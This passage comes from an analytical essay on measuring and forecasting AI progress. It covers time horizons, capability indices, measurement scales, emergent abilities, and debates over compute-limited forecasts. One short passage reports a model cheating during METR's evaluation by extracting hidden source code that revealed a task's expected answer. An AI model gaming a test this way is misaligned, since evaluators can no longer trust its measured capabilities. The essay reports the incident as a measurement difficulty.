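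Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task suite has few very long tasks and that their human completion times are often estimates. In January, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, despite the uncertainty, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

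METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the results but treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A chart that ends in unreliable measurements can't show whether growth has continued, slowed or sped up.

Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

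METR has since broadened its methods. In September, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest in training a language model quickly (METR, 2026). In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### Two technologies that multiply

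Ge and colleagues accept that reasoning models drove recent growth but expect the growth to end. Besides the single S-shaped curve described earlier, they propose a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning. The value of r is zero for a model without reasoning. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves over time and level off at 1, while γ₁ and γ₂ are constants.

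The parts multiply because reasoning depends on a good base model and increases what that model can do. With an invented γ₂ of 9, reasoning multiplies the horizon by 1.9 when r is 0.1, by 5.5 when r is 0.5 and by 10 when r is 1. The horizon therefore almost triples as r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but less than doubles as r rises from 0.5 to 1.

When one technology takes over as another levels off, their combined curve can resemble a single exponential. In the fit, the base model's curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, soon after the first reasoning models appeared, and the reasoning curve reaches its own in June 2026. After both curves flatten, only a new breakthrough of similar size would keep the horizon growing.

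Ge and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simplified model, a product of several S-shaped curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last one. On a logarithmic axis, it can only slow down, so it can't reproduce the acceleration of 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that acceleration because its reasoning factor starts at 1 and then climbs.

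The fit is weak evidence for a plateau. The average squared error was 204 for the two S-shaped curves and 340 for METR's exponential. These errors were measured in minutes, so a 20-minute error on a model with a horizon of almost three hours counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal proportional errors. The two-part model also has more parameters, and neither curve was tested on new data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

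### The plateau and later releases

Models have already exceeded the ceiling implied by the single S-shaped curve. Such a curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which Ge and colleagues placed on 6 June 2025. In their data, o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes that April and Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July, so the curve should level off at about 200 minutes. METR's newer tasks give higher values for the same models (214 minutes instead of 137 for GPT-5), which would raise the ceiling to a little over five hours. Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly above the adjusted ceiling, and Mythos Preview's horizon is at least three times that ceiling.

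The two-part model is harder to refute. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and flattens only afterwards, when time horizons are no longer reliable and the ECI is only a rough substitute. In the model, both the base and reasoning curves are at least halfway to their ceilings after June 2026, so neither can double again. The horizon can therefore grow less than fourfold, which corresponds to a gain of less than about 10 ECI points at five points per doubling. Fable 5 set the record at 162.5 that June, so the model implies that scores should stay below about 172.

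In September, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 167 for the model of that name. The straight line that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models predicted 165.3, and the score fell within its 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. A plateau had looked possible before then, because neither GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) nor Claude Opus 5 (161.6), both released in July, beat Fable 5.

Astra's score therefore fits continued growth at a constant pace, but it doesn't rule out the two-part model, because the gain was less than half of the 10 points remaining under that model. If the line continues, the record will pass 172 in late February 2027. A score well above that would count strongly against the two-part model as fitted. The general idea could still be kept by adding a third technology, but it gives no firm prediction if a new breakthrough can be added whenever growth continues.

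### Programming and mathematics

All three measures that accelerated rely on programming and mathematics tasks. Epoch AI notes that developers have targeted these fields, where a computer can check answers. Work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much. WeirdML V2, which did not accelerate, is also a coding benchmark, so the acceleration may not extend to all programming. METR's study of Anthropic has a similar limitation, because the company's index covers tasks with easily verified answers.

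Data from everyday work suggest slower growth than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's figures on how its staff use AI. The length of research task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must score them, whereas real work is messier. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend, but the data include the kind of work that benchmarks leave out.

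## Why the answer depends on the scale

On Epoch AI's capability index, progress since 2023 looks like two nearly straight lines, the second steeper than the first. METR's time horizon, plotted in hours, curves upward increasingly steeply. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the two charts show essentially the same history on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

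### What a claim about pace requires

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order. Finishing places in a race show who was faster, but not by how much. An interval scale has equal units, which makes differences comparable, so warming from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as much as warming from 100 to 120. A ratio scale also has a true zero. Celsius lacks one, so 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree.

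Calling progress linear or accelerating means comparing the sizes of gains, which requires an interval scale. Calling one model "ten times as capable" as another requires a ratio scale. Suppose three models released a year apart score 1, 2 and 3. The gains are equal, so progress is linear. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, and progress accelerates. Taking square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, and progress slows. All three sets of scores rank the models identically, so someone who trusts only the ranking can't choose between them.

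Lewis's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim about the rate of AI progress needs a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of capability.
2. Two links connect a score with capability. One runs from the score to the skill that the test measures, such as answering maths questions, and the other from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at maths.
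3. Loose links are enough to preserve order, so a model with a higher score is probably more capable.
4. Equal units survive only if both links are close to exact laws, and no current measure of AI has such links.
5. Current scores can therefore rank models, but they can't show whether capability itself grows linearly or exponentially.

Sprinting comes close to meeting the standard in the fourth premise, because someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. Football does not come close, because a great player runs only a little faster than an ordinary professional, and no test score rises in proportion to footballing ability.

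A real ratio scale for the first link does not fix the problem with the second. Chess ratings, for example, convert into odds of winning, and the same method works for tests if each question counts as a game. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, twice the 1 to 2 of a model that answers a third. But odds also depend on how well the contest detects differences between contestants. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, whoever the employer is. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will choose her almost every time, while one who notices only differences of 50% will often choose Bob.

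### The units of the ECI

The ECI uses a logistic curve to convert benchmark scores into capability, and the shape of that curve determines the size of the units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 27% to 50% and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit. If the curve were a straight line that stopped at 0% and 100%, the first rise would count for more than three times as much as the second. Lewis notes that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried both shapes and found almost no difference in fit, with an R-squared of 0.8641 for the logistic curve and 0.8683 for the straight line. These results therefore give no reason to prefer either set of units.

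Lewis considers this a minor problem, because the choice of curve mostly affects the gaps between neighbouring models rather than the broad trend. He worries more about how people build benchmarks. Designers aim for tests that separate the current leading models, so the tests change as the models improve. A newer test may cover a narrower range of ability, so a small improvement raises the score a lot. The ECI's method can distinguish better models from more sensitive tests, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can only rank the models.

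The mix of tests changed too. Many benchmarks published from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis found that these newer benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones. He suggests that the index may have come to favour what reasoning models do best, which would exaggerate the acceleration of 2024, but admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. The slopes would look the same if tests had become better at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones and the method had correctly allowed for it. Older tests may also appear less steep because most models in the data score near the maximum on them.

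*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) offers some support for a shift. A single common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. If models' abilities have become less correlated, a single overall score depends more on which abilities the tests emphasise. Four models are far too few to establish a shift, as Krakauer acknowledges, and scores near a benchmark's maximum correlate less anyway because the differences between them are mostly noise.

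### Why time horizons grow exponentially

A time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, so it seems to avoid these problems. Lewis traces its exponential growth to the way people's working times vary. As tasks get harder, the time a person needs tends to grow by a constant factor instead of a constant amount:

time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Lewis could answer a multiplication question instantly but would need weeks with the textbooks for a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If each unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by ten, AI models that master one more unit each year have a horizon that grows tenfold each year, even though the gain in difficulty is constant. In METR's results, which fit this account, each additional 6% of the tasks that a model completes corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon. Successive models might therefore complete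 50%, 56%, 62% and 68% of the tasks, a steady gain, while their horizons go from one hour to two, four and eight.

A task's length in hours also depends on whom METR times. Its own engineers completed some tasks from their regular work about ten times as fast as the people it recruited for timing. Dividing every task's length by ten would not change the doubling time, but if the horizon doubles every four months, it would delay each milestone, such as a 40-hour horizon, by 13 months.

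Lewis also argues that measuring capability in minutes leads to an absurd result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between them would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The example is shaky because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain and the step is much smaller on the 80% horizon. But the argument holds for anything with a constant doubling time, since each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. It is a good reason not to treat minutes as units of capability, but it doesn't apply to the logarithm of the horizon, on which every doubling counts equally.

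### One growth rate, many ladders

The choice of scale matters for a ladder because someone has to decide how far apart to put the steps. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months without any change of pace. The time between steps at h₁ and h₂ hours is then

interval = 4 × log₂(h₂/h₁) months

From one hour to eight is three doublings, or 12 months. The same growth produces very different ladders:

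| Steps, in hours | Intervals, in months | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 40, 167, 2,000 | 12, 9, 8, 14 | Speeds up, then slows |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 4, 2.3, 1.7 | Accelerates |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 13, 13, 13 | Constant |
| 1, 2, 8, 64 | 4, 8, 12 | Slows |

The steps in the first row are one hour, then one working day, week, month and year. A historian who used these natural-looking milestones would report shortening intervals and then a 14-month wait. The last wait is longer only because a working year contains 12 working months, while a working month contains little more than four working weeks.

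With steady exponential growth, the time between milestones shrinks if each milestone adds the same number of hours, stays constant if each multiplies the hours by the same factor, and lengthens if that factor grows from one milestone to the next. This growth can therefore produce any pattern of intervals, depending on where the milestones are set.

Dating a milestone doesn't require an interval scale. A model first reaches an eight-hour horizon on the same day whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. An interval scale is needed when someone treats the steps as equal in size and uses the time between milestones to measure speed. No such scale exists for the six-step ladder, so we can't tell whether the step from image classification to object detection is as large as the step from the transformer to DALL-E.

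### Pass marks and "emergent" abilities

A ladder of milestones records when systems passed a threshold, and a threshold can make smooth improvement look like a jump. This possibility was central to a dispute that began when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

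Versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then their scores rose sharply. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³ FLOP to show a similar rise. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times as much compute.

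In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens counts only if every token is right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

This treats errors as independent, which the researchers admit is only an approximation. For answers of ten tokens, it gives:

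| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one from each model to the next, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden, because the weakest model in the table would most likely score exactly zero on 100 questions.

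Schaeffer's team tested this on GPT-3 models with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers in the same outputs, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they counted only perfect answers but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also created jumps where none had been reported. As some small networks for reconstructing images grew, their error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

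Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noticed that small models' probabilities for the right answers improved while their scores stayed flat. But they considered strict scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick one option. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 49% to 51% goes from wrong to right. On the LaMDA tasks they could check, the jumps disappeared under a score based on the probabilities themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible.

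### Some jumps survive a smoother score

Later work suggests that the choice of score does not explain every jump. According to Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), performance on certain tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even when the score is continuous. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a counterexample to using loss as a guide to ability, in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on unfamiliar data.

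Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, gave an explanation that contradicts part of each side's account. They trained small transformers hundreds of times from different random starting weights, on sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not. The groups remained distinct when performance was measured with a continuous score. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

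Suppose a successful training run scores 80 and a failed one scores 5, and that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. The average score rises evenly, from 12.5 to 27.5, 42.5, 57.5 and 72.5. But developers usually train only one model at each size, so the scores they see typically jump from 5 to 80. That jump reflects a real difference between the models, though the size at which it appears is partly luck.

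Zhao's team found a similar split in language models with 0.5 billion weights, after randomly resetting their final layers and retraining them. Much of the difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the required multiple-choice format. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models with up to 410 million weights improved suddenly, at random times in training, when they learned the attention patterns a task needs. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

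When a capability appears abruptly on a ladder of milestones, the cause may be a strict pass mark, a real change inside the model or a lucky training run, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which.

### A bend on a fixed scale

One reply to Lewis is that a change of slope is still a fact about the scale on which it occurs. If METR's horizon doubles faster after 2024, then the length of software task that models can complete is growing faster, whatever this implies about capability in general. That is enough for a forecaster who wants to predict only the horizon.

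The reply is stronger for sudden changes than for gradual ones. If y is a smooth rescaling f of a measure x, then

slope of y = f′(x) × slope of x

A smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after a sudden bend by the same factor, f′(x), so their ratio does not change. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the ECI's growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at a single date. The pace at that date would still rise 1.9-fold on any smooth rescaling. A gradual curve, however, can be straightened or bent the other way by a suitable rescaling. The evidence for acceleration in 2024 therefore depends less on the choice of axis than any claim about steady exponential growth does.

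However, the data are too noisy to show whether the bend was sudden, and the protection fails if the scale has a kink at that point. Lewis suspects that METR's scale has such a kink. The easiest quarter or so of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Longer tasks separate models more sharply because they require many actions in a row. Raising the reliability of each action from 98% to 99% barely affects a one-action task, but it raises the success rate on a 50-action task from 36% to 61%. Models' overall scores began to climb faster at about the point where they had mastered the short tasks. That timing is consistent with his explanation, but also with a real acceleration that happened to begin then.

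### Hours and money

Other defenders of these measures can say that some scales matter in themselves. Employers pay for hours of work, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much, even if it is not twice as intelligent. Lewis takes this argument seriously and considers economic measures the least bad option.

For time horizons, the reply only partly succeeds, because the usual horizon is measured at a 50% success rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the 80% horizon is about four times shorter, and the near-perfect reliability needed for unsupervised work shortens it much further. A constant factor of four would not change the growth rate, but it would delay every milestone by two doublings, or eight months if each doubling takes four months. Time horizons are also only loosely linked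 to output. Lewis notes that while the horizon grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers found anything from a 20% loss in productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

Money is a true ratio scale, so a company's revenue can literally double. But revenue depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, as well as what the product can do. Cost comparisons can mislead too. Margondai and colleagues criticise the claim that AI models complete professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people, because it leaves out the work of specifying tasks and checking the results. Money can be used to measure whether AI's economic value is accelerating, but most ladders are meant to answer a different question.

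### Agreement between measures

If several measures show acceleration at the same time, it is less likely to be a quirk of any one of them. How much less likely depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each of two measures has a 20% chance of showing a false acceleration. If their errors are independent, both will do so 4% of the time. If the same flaw causes both errors, the figure is still 20%, so the second measure adds no evidence.

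The ECI and the time horizon are only partly independent measures. They use different sets of tests, and METR timed people on its tasks, which the ECI's method does not require. But both depend heavily on programming, and both move to harder and probably sharper tests as models improve. Krakauer describes a further source of shared error, in which developers optimise their models for known benchmarks and benchmark designers take account of what current models can do. The agreement between the two measures is evidence of a change in 2024, but weaker evidence than two unrelated measures would provide.

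WeirdML V2, the coding benchmark that showed no acceleration, is inconclusive. Lewis counts it in his favour because it is a single test with a low slope, so it could not have been skewed in the same way. But its record before reasoning models is short enough that a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

A better check would be to recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks published before 2024. Lewis did not do this because, with so little data, noise might hide a real bend. A straight line would therefore not prove his view. But if the bend still appeared, the newer reasoning benchmarks could not have caused it.

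## Forecasting the next step from the ladder

A forecaster can use the dates of past steps on the ladder to estimate how long the next one will take, and may also be able to infer from the steps themselves what AI systems still lack. The dates are the simpler starting point, but they give a very wide range of estimates.

### A forecast from the dates alone

The six-step ladder has five steps in the 10.5 years or so after AlexNet. If steps arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, the chance that the next one takes longer than t years is

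P(wait longer than t) = (1 + t/10.5)^(−5)

The five past intervals and the coming one, laid end to end, form a single stretch of time divided by five dates. At a constant rate, each date is equally likely to fall anywhere in that stretch. The coming interval takes up more than half of it only if all five dates fall in the first half. The chance of that is (1/2)⁵, so the next step has a 3% chance of taking longer than another 10.5 years. The formula applies the same reasoning to other waits.

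| Wait after GPT-4 | Chance that the next step takes longer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 95% |
| 1 year | 63% |
| 1.6 years | 50% |
| 3 years | 28% |
| 5 years | 14% |
| 8.6 years | 5% |

The median wait is about 1.6 years, and the 90% range is 0.1 to 8.6 years. A forecaster who knew that the rate was exactly one step per 2.1 years would still have a range of 0.1 to 6.3 years. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from chance, and the rest comes from doubt about the rate.

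If made when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, this forecast would have done well if reasoning models count as the next step, because they arrived 18 months later. If nothing since GPT-4 deserves a place on the ladder, the wait had reached three years and eight months by November 2026. The formula gave a 22% chance of a wait at least that long, so the forecast is vague enough that this outcome would not refute it either.

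The formula can also account for time without a new step. If reasoning models and computer use count as steps, seven occurred in the 14.1 years to November 2026, the last in October 2024. Replacing 10.5 with 14.1 and the exponent 5 with 7 gives a median wait of 1.5 years from November 2026, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 7.5 years.

The forecast for the next step depends less on the assumption of a constant rate than one might expect. If the rate of steps doubled every ten years, the median wait after GPT-4 would fall from 1.6 years to 1.1, and the top of the range from 8.6 years to 5.1. Acceleration would make a large difference over several steps, but the wait for a single step depends mostly on chance.

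Two other assumptions are more troublesome. The first is that steps are independent, although one advance can quickly set off another. The second is that people will choose future steps as strictly as past ones. Because of recency selection, a forecaster watching for the next step will probably identify one too soon, and later historians may drop it from the list.

The forecast also doesn't indicate what the next step will be, since the median is the same for a household robot as for a program that runs a company.

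### The Erdil and Besiroglu argument

A ladder can be more useful for forecasting if each step represents a competence that AI systems need to do human work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used such a ladder in Patel's April 2025 podcast interview, *AGI is still 30 years away* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They had worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

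Erdil's starting point was that nobody can simply extrapolate a trend to the date of full automation. AI had automated such a small share of the economy that extending that trend would give an answer in centuries, which he did not believe. He proposed counting the big competences instead, and Besiroglu filled in the numbers:

1. Training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude between AlexNet and the largest models of 2025.
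2. Over roughly that period, AI systems gained about three big competences: playing complex games, using language well, and abstract reasoning, including mathematics and coding. That is one every three years, or one every three orders of magnitude.
3. Doing all remote work would take several more, perhaps coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images, sound and text together.
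4. Only three or four more orders of magnitude are feasible before data centres, power supply and chip factories take up a sizeable share of world output.
5. The remaining competences will therefore probably take decades.

Erdil estimated that an AI system that can do literally everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045. Besiroglu would shorten that by about five years, or 20%. Erdil's date was 20 years away, although the interview's title gives the figure as 30.

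The figures in the first two premises cover slightly different periods. Besiroglu spoke of the past ten years, but AlexNet was twelve and a half years old at the time. Three competences in twelve and a half years is about one every four years. Nine orders of magnitude more compute than AlexNet used is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 22 times the estimate for GPT-4.

### Counting the competences

The conclusion depends heavily on how finely one divides past progress. The reasoning amounts to a proportion:

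orders needed = orders spent × (competences remaining / competences gained)

The following table assumes nine orders spent since AlexNet.

| Competences gained | Competences remaining | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |

If the ladder's six steps replace Besiroglu's three, each competence takes only 1.5 orders of magnitude. Three more would then take 4.5, slightly more than the three or four he thinks are left. But a list that separates labelling a picture from finding the objects in it should divide the remaining work just as finely. "The ability to act independently" might become operating a web browser, recovering from mistakes and keeping to a plan for several weeks. If the three remaining competences become six, the total is again nine orders of magnitude.

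The number of past steps hardly matters as long as the list of steps taken and the list of missing competences use the same standard. The forecast depends on how much of the way AI systems have come, which the ladder doesn't show because it lists only steps already taken. Erdil pointed out that someone trying to name the important software innovations of the next 10 or 15 years would probably not even have thought of the right kind. Someone trying to list the missing competences faces the same difficulty.

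Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons to expect a long list. One is that people tend to sum up a job by its most visible task, as if travel agents only booked flights and hotels. That task often takes up a small part of the working day, so automating it leaves the rest of the job in place.

The other reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI tends to progress quickly on tasks people find hard and slowly on tasks people find easy. Multiplying 100-digit numbers, for example, was among the first problems computers solved. Besiroglu attributed the paradox to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to improve movement and perception but very little time to improve skill at chess. The tasks that impress people may therefore be the easier ones for AI.

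A person who is good at programming contests is usually also a good engineer, but the two abilities are less closely linked in AI systems. Besiroglu cited o3-mini, which he thought was perhaps the best model at contest problems but not at helping people write code. Erdil cited a Claude model that got stuck for 48 hours in Mount Moon, a Pokémon cave, though it could probably have explained how to get out.

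These examples support the claim that something was missing in 2025. They do not show how many separate things were missing, since a single weakness, such as poor memory over long tasks, could cause many different failures.

### Years or orders of magnitude

Because compute grew fairly steadily, the past fits a rate of one competence every three years as well as it fits one for every three orders of magnitude of compute. The two rates give very different forecasts. At the first, three more competences would arrive by 2034. At the second, those three would require nine more orders of magnitude of compute, but under the fourth premise compute can grow by only three or four before its growth slows.

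Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that pace, the first three or four orders of magnitude would take five to seven years from April 2025. If compute then grew tenfold every three years, a hypothetical rate, the other five or six would take 15 to 18 years. The last competence would arrive between 2046 and 2048, close to Erdil's date. The forecast of decades therefore comes almost entirely from tying progress to compute.

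The history of the six steps only partly supports that link between compute and progress. AlexNet depended on hardware that did not exist when researchers developed convolutional networks. But the transformer translated into French slightly better than the best earlier systems while using about a fiftieth of their compute. A good idea can cut the compute a step needs by more than a factor of ten, and the ladder does not show when the next such idea will come.

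### The unhobbling objection

Patel's main objection was that current models may already have most of what they need. He described removing an artificial restriction on a model as "unhobbling", a term he credited to a friend, Leopold. Examples include training the model to hold a conversation, giving it time to reason before it answers, and letting it see the emails and messages an employee would see. If the underlying intelligence is already there, removing restrictions should be much easier than creating new abilities.

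He offered two precedents. Turning a language model into ChatGPT took about 1% more compute, and teaching models to reason also seemed to take only a small fraction of the total compute. An extra 1% is 0.004 orders of magnitude, far less than the three orders of magnitude Besiroglu counted per competence.

Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy to develop only to people who already have everything it depends on. In 2015, a team would have needed tens of thousands of graphics cards, trillions of words of training data, and ways to make the finished model run fast enough to be useful. Each tenfold increase in scale would have brought new engineering problems. He expected that the ability to act independently would also look fairly simple in hindsight, after years of work on what it depends on.

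Erdil also drew a parallel with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. He said that five years earlier, someone could have called it a small general intelligence that only needed text and context. He added that people did try to apply its methods to mathematics and other fields, without much success.

Patel answered that researchers in 2015 had no foundation for general reasoning, whereas those in 2025 had trained language models and several ways to build on them. This is the main point on which he and Besiroglu disagree. Besiroglu is right that reasoning also required the years of scaling before it. But that scaling is already done, so a forecast should depend on the additional resources the next competence needs. The 1% figures show that this addition can be tiny, but they do not guarantee that it will be next time, and AlphaZero shows that an impressive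 system can turn out to be the wrong foundation.

New software settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any retraining, which supports Patel's view. Part of what had looked like a missing ability to plan was a restriction in the software around the model.

### The tests they named

Erdil and Besiroglu named several results that would or would not change their minds, so one can compare their expectations with what happened.

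Erdil said that computer-using models could not book a flight properly in April 2025, but he expected them to by the end of that year. A model passed 60% on OSWorld within that period, which makes his forecast look reasonable, though the benchmark measures more than flight bookings. By late November 2026, thezvi's *AI #196* described buying and selling through AI agents as rising rapidly. Erdil considered booking a flight too simple to be much evidence about whole jobs.

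Besiroglu said he would change his view substantially if a model could download an arbitrary new game from Steam, an online game shop, and finish it without having seen a guide. The closest well-known benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, which uses unexplained games, and GPT-6 Astra scored near the maximum on it with OpenAI's memory features. That result meets part of his test, but the benchmark's games are abstract puzzles, and Besiroglu wanted a model to combine long memory, vision, reasoning and action in a commercial game.

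In 2025 Erdil had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting to a mathematician, although the models knew more mathematics than any person. Nineteen months later, thezvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to the newsletter, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

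If the report is right, the result goes far beyond the small curiosity for a Sunday magazine that Erdil said would have been enough. It still differs from his test, because he asked for a new concept and a proof can succeed without one. A computer check also shows only that a proof is correct, not how much of it came from the model rather than its human partner. Even so, someone who shared Erdil's view in 2025 should now be much less confident that models can't do original mathematics.

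Besiroglu gave OpenAI perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in annual revenue. He said that reaching $100 billion would not change his mind much, but reaching $500 billion would. OpenAI was still far short of $500 billion in late 2026. A company whose revenue grows three- or fourfold a year would take only 14 to 18 months to go from $100 billion to $500 billion.

The weakness that Besiroglu stressed most was judgement, such as deciding which research direction will prove useful later, and the latest evidence supports him. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement in METR's update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's researchers found none of the tests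 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same update, METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

Within 19 months, models had made striking progress in mathematics and computer use, but much less in judgement. The two forecasters underestimated the progress in mathematics, but their general claim that models gain abilities unevenly has held up.

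### Limits on compute and money

Besiroglu's limit of three or four orders of magnitude came from studies of constraints such as energy and graphics chip production. Some of that growth could come from diverting existing chip production to AI. Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5% in early 2025. Using all of that production for AI would have raised the supply twentyfold, or by 1.3 orders of magnitude. Any further growth requires new factories, better chips or longer training runs, and new factories and power stations take years to build.

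Spending has a similar ceiling. In the interview, Patel estimated the relevant investment at about 2% of economic output, and Besiroglu thought it was less. If it started at 1%, it could grow a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude, before it took up the whole economy, and in practice it would have to stop well before that. The rest of the growth in computation has to come from cheaper computing.

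For now, frontier AI companies' revenue is growing faster than before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in the part of 2026 it covers. These figures exclude Google's Gemini. More revenue pays for more compute, which can produce models that earn more.

Those growth rates can rise even if no company speeds up. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts at 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 100 to 415, 2,103 and 13,859, so it grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Once the faster company earns nearly all the revenue, combined growth levels off at about tenfold a year. Whether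 revenue really accelerates then depends on how long Anthropic can keep growing tenfold.

Developers could also slow down deliberately. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier laboratories to slow development of new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Nobody could predict the outcome of such a dispute from the dates of past steps.

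### AI systems that do AI research

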